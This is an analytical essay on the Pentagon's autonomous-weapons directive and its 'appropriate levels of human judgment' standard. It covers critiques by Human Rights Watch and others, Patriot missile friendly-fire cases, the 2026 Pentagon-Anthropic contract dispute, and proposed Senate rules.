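"Minor" fairly describes the changes to the standard of human judgment and to the basic review process, which Scharre also considers largely unchanged. It fits the changes to the exemptions less well, because they now cover some weapons that used to need approval from three top officials.

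Horowitz also stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work, meaning laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. This exclusion was large at the time. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental. But the exclusion does not let the military send an unreviewed prototype to war, because the directive counts prototypes in operational use as fielded.

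Human Rights Watch and Horowitz agree that the directive doesn't prohibit any weapon, but Human Rights Watch considers this the directive's main failing. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on any autonomous weapon that targets people. The directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if the reviewing officials approve them or the deputy secretary waives the review.

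This disagreement reflects two ideas of what is wrong with autonomous weapons. One is that they may hit the wrong target. Testing, training and limits on the area of operation all help with that, and the 2023 text has more of these than the old one. The other is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, in which case passing tests does not make a weapon any more acceptable. The drafters plainly had the first idea in mind. They added a sentence to the definition of failure explaining that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right policy for the weapons it wants to ban.

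Some of Human Rights Watch's other criticisms do not depend on supporting a ban. The directive is internal Defense Department policy, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to police and border agencies. It allows foreign sales through the existing export procedures, and the United States no longer has sole control of a weapon once it is sold. Human Rights Watch also asks for transparency about the reviews, which is its strongest point on the directive's own terms. The directive relies on the judgment of a few officials, and outsiders cannot assess that judgment without knowing what the officials approved, rejected or waived.

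Human Rights Watch, citing correspondence with Klare, suggests that the clearer procedures may also speed up the development of autonomous weapons. That is plausible, because an officer who believed the Pentagon banned such weapons had no reason to propose one, and the revised directive explains where to send the request.

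## Whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" limits anything in practice

Atherton has written and spoken about the soldier or commander whose judgment the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" relies on, and their work gives good reasons to doubt that this person's presence is enough. They have no known article about the phrase itself or about the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

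In November 2021 Atherton was a guest on an episode of the podcast Flash Forward about whether a robot should be allowed to kill. Atherton expected militaries to add autonomy to machines they already had, and "remotely controlled warfare" to give way to "remotely directed warfare" within about a decade. A robot might walk alongside a squad, spot something and alert a soldier by tablet, and the soldier would have to click yes or no. The host, Rose Eveleth, asked how to make sure that people in such arrangements understand the information and do not simply defer to the machine. Eveleth also remarked that "on paper" the US military wants a human involved in decisions to kill.

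Under Directive 3000.09, the robot with the tablet is a semi-autonomous weapon system because a person selects each target. It therefore needs no senior review, whether the soldier studies the scene for ten minutes or glances at a small picture for two seconds and always clicks yes. People may exercise the least judgment over some of the weapons that senior officials never review.

Atherton described real cases of this in a 2022 Brookings essay, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. On March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot air-defense battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers fired as the computer recommended and killed both crew members. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft failed,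 so automation was not the only cause.

The Army had also set up its Patriots for heavy missile attacks that never came. In the first 30 days of the war, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have countered, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would usually have been wrong.

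A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Atherton cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which found that the operator accepted the computer's advice to fire without checking the evidence himself. A human was fully in the loop, but that did not prevent the shootdown. Atherton also cites John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study these incidents. Hawley wrote that people are very poor at supervising automation that is used because it supposedly does the job better than they can.

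Atherton suggests designing autonomous systems that put machines at risk before people, rather than giving up autonomy. A drone can wait or move closer to check a target, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. But on Flash Forward they also said that commanders and politicians become more likely to encourage violence if a weapon makes it seem less risky, an objection that applies even when the weapon makes no errors. More human judgment over each attack would not help with that, because the humans are the ones deciding that force has become less risky.

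### What the phrase asks for

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that the standard requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it by hand. Someone must assess the surroundings, determine that the use is careful and lawful, and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The briefing says explicitly that the requirement does not put a human in the loop, and Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, wrote the same in 2025. A 2018 United States submission to the Geneva weapons talks also separates judgment over the use of force from control of the weapon, and says that less human involvement can be appropriate.

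Suppose a commander sends a drone over a valley for six hours to kill anyone carrying a rifle. The commander has decided how, when, where and why to use force, but the drone picks each victim. Whether that is an "appropriate" level of judgment depends on facts such as how many farmers in the valley carry rifles, and the directive leaves officials to weigh those facts.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" rules out a weapon that launches itself. It also rules out one so unpredictable that its commander could not tell what releasing it would lead to, because nobody can sensibly judge a use of force without a fair idea of what it will be. This is a real limit that could matter for weapons that rely on machine learning, but most armies would observe it anyway for their own safety.

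The best argument for such a flexible standard is what the Army did after the Patriot accidents. According to the manual that Atherton cites, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, crews can choose either mode and typically use the automatic one. This difference is sensible because a ballistic missile leaves little time and has nobody on board, while an aircraft may be friendly. "Appropriate levels" allows both modes. Requiring a person to approve every shot would weaken the defense against missiles, and allowing automatic fire at everything would endanger pilots.

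However, the restriction on crews comes from the manual, and the Army could not have derived it from the directive's phrase. The restriction also has a weakness, because it depends on the computer classifying targets correctly. The computer had classified both of the jets shot down in 2003 as missiles, of kinds that crews may still engage automatically.

Horowitz has also defended precision weapons on humanitarian grounds. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, he said that an attack like a recent one on a Hezbollah compound would once have taken a couple dozen aircraft dropping tens of thousands of pounds of bombs. That is a strong case for better guidance, but Atherton pointed out after the Stanford hearing in 2019 that guidance does not help people the shooter has wrongly chosen as targets.

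Critics want a minimum level of human judgment that holds in every case. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control, the campaigners' standard. That would settle the case of the valley, since people would have to decide on each use of force. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because a human operator approved the attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision of autonomous weapons turns into rubber-stamping under real conditions, because people trust the machine, have little time and think more slowly than it does. If that is right, a stricter rule about who must approve an attack will achieve little unless it also gives that person time and independent information.

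The directive's wording makes this harder to fix because it requires weapons to be designed to "allow" people to exercise judgment. A tablet with a "no" button allows that, even if nobody ever presses it. The senior review before fielding goes further, since officials must verify that the weapon, its controls and its training have demonstrably allowed judgment, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

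### What is known about reviews and waivers

If the standard stops weapons, the effect should be most visible in senior review, where three top officials have to apply it. No weapon appears to have been publicly identified as passing that review, failing it or receiving a waiver. In late 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, according to a copy of the story in Techlife News, *Pentagon’s AI Initiatives Accelerate Hard Decisions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A background paper distributed by CDA (2025), a debate association, says the United States is not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, and that some senior leaders think it may have to develop them if its competitors do.

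An empty public record is weak evidence of restraint. Reviewers may have rejected weapons, but they may also have approved some in secret or received no requests. Much of the work on autonomy was at the research stage, which the directive does not cover. The prospect of a review may also persuade some engineers to keep an operator in the design, but outsiders cannot measure this effect of the policy.

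The widespread but mistaken belief inside the Pentagon that the directive banned autonomous weapons probably held back development for some years. The evidence for this restraint is stronger than for any other, but the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" did not cause it.

Congress gets more information than the public does. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary of defense to report and explain any change to the directive to the defense committees within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that another law, for fiscal year 2025, requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could show whether senior review has ever blocked a weapon, but they would help public debate only if lawmakers or the Pentagon released their contents.

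### The break with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic says its model Claude became the department's most widely used advanced AI model, for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the same reports, Anthropic asked about the department's use of Claude, which led officials to worry that the company might try to restrict it. The department then reportedly asked AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

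Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms, but not to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said that today's systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction from a district court in March, but the Congressional Research Service reports that an appeals court decision on April 8 undid it.

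The directive could do little to reassure Anthropic about the phrase "all lawful purposes" because it is policy, not law. If the deputy secretary waived senior review for an autonomous weapon, or the department rewrote the standard of human judgment, using Claude in that weapon could still be lawful. A contract clause would have bound the Pentagon in a way that its own policy does not.

The Pentagon gave up a widely used product rather than accept a written limit on autonomous weapons, which suggests that it wants to keep the option open. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes a little further than the evidence when it calls the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. A government can refuse to let a supplier veto military decisions without planning to do what the supplier forbids, and the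 Congressional Research Service says the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in autonomous weapons.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the department's side in a podcast interview reported by SecurityWeek, saying the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. His example was Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, which would have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target, while an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space.

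Michael's example is an easy case because there are no friendly jets in space to mistake for missiles, and the directive has always allowed automatic missile defenses such as Aegis and Phalanx. The harder cases are on the ground, among people. Still, a scale that matched levels of autonomy to levels of risk could give "appropriate" the definite meaning it lacks, especially if the Pentagon published it. Michael's view also carries unusual weight because his office is one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

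### The overdue update

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. By early December no new version had been publicly reported. One may still exist, because the law requires the department to notify congressional committees but not the public. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 text and its standard of human judgment remain in force.

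The Pentagon is giving the people who will have to apply the updated standard their organization and money before it gives them the standard. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the fiscal year 2027 budget request sought roughly $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo issued two months later set deadlines for establishing the command more firmly (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

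One question for the update is whether the directive should cover software that chooses targets for other weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it does not cover systems that analyze intelligence, recommend targets or rank options for commanders. The military already uses such systems. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a permanent program. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

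CSIS proposes to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would stop a developer from escaping review by moving the decision from the drone to a command network. It would not cover the systems that worry Rosen and Anderson-Samways, because a person still approves those systems' recommendations. Atherton's soldier with the tablet and an officer approving a long list of targets at a desk would also remain outside senior review.

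### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give "appropriate levels of human judgment" more content in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase, which the article says "has lacked a clear definition", and adds requirements. The rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

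The directive calls for designs that allow people to exercise judgment, while the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. Under the draft, the department would be failing its obligation if an operator approved every recommendation without looking, even if the tablet worked perfectly. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the department would have to log failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Investigators could use these records to find out how often operators reject a recommendation and how long they take to decide, which would be better evidence of human judgment than a statement that someone was in the loop.

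The draft would write the existing review process into law. It would also ban the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a kind of flat prohibition the directive doesn't contain. Enforcement looks less secure, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

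The most demanding provisions concern supervision. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The Defense Innovation Board had declined to require even a human off switch. Read strictly, the Senate text would rule out a loitering munition that keeps searching for targets after the enemy jams its radio link. Atherton had identified this drawback of human control in 2021. If the Pentagon could satisfy the provision with a timer that ends the mission, it could keep the weapon, but nobody would supervise it while it chose targets.
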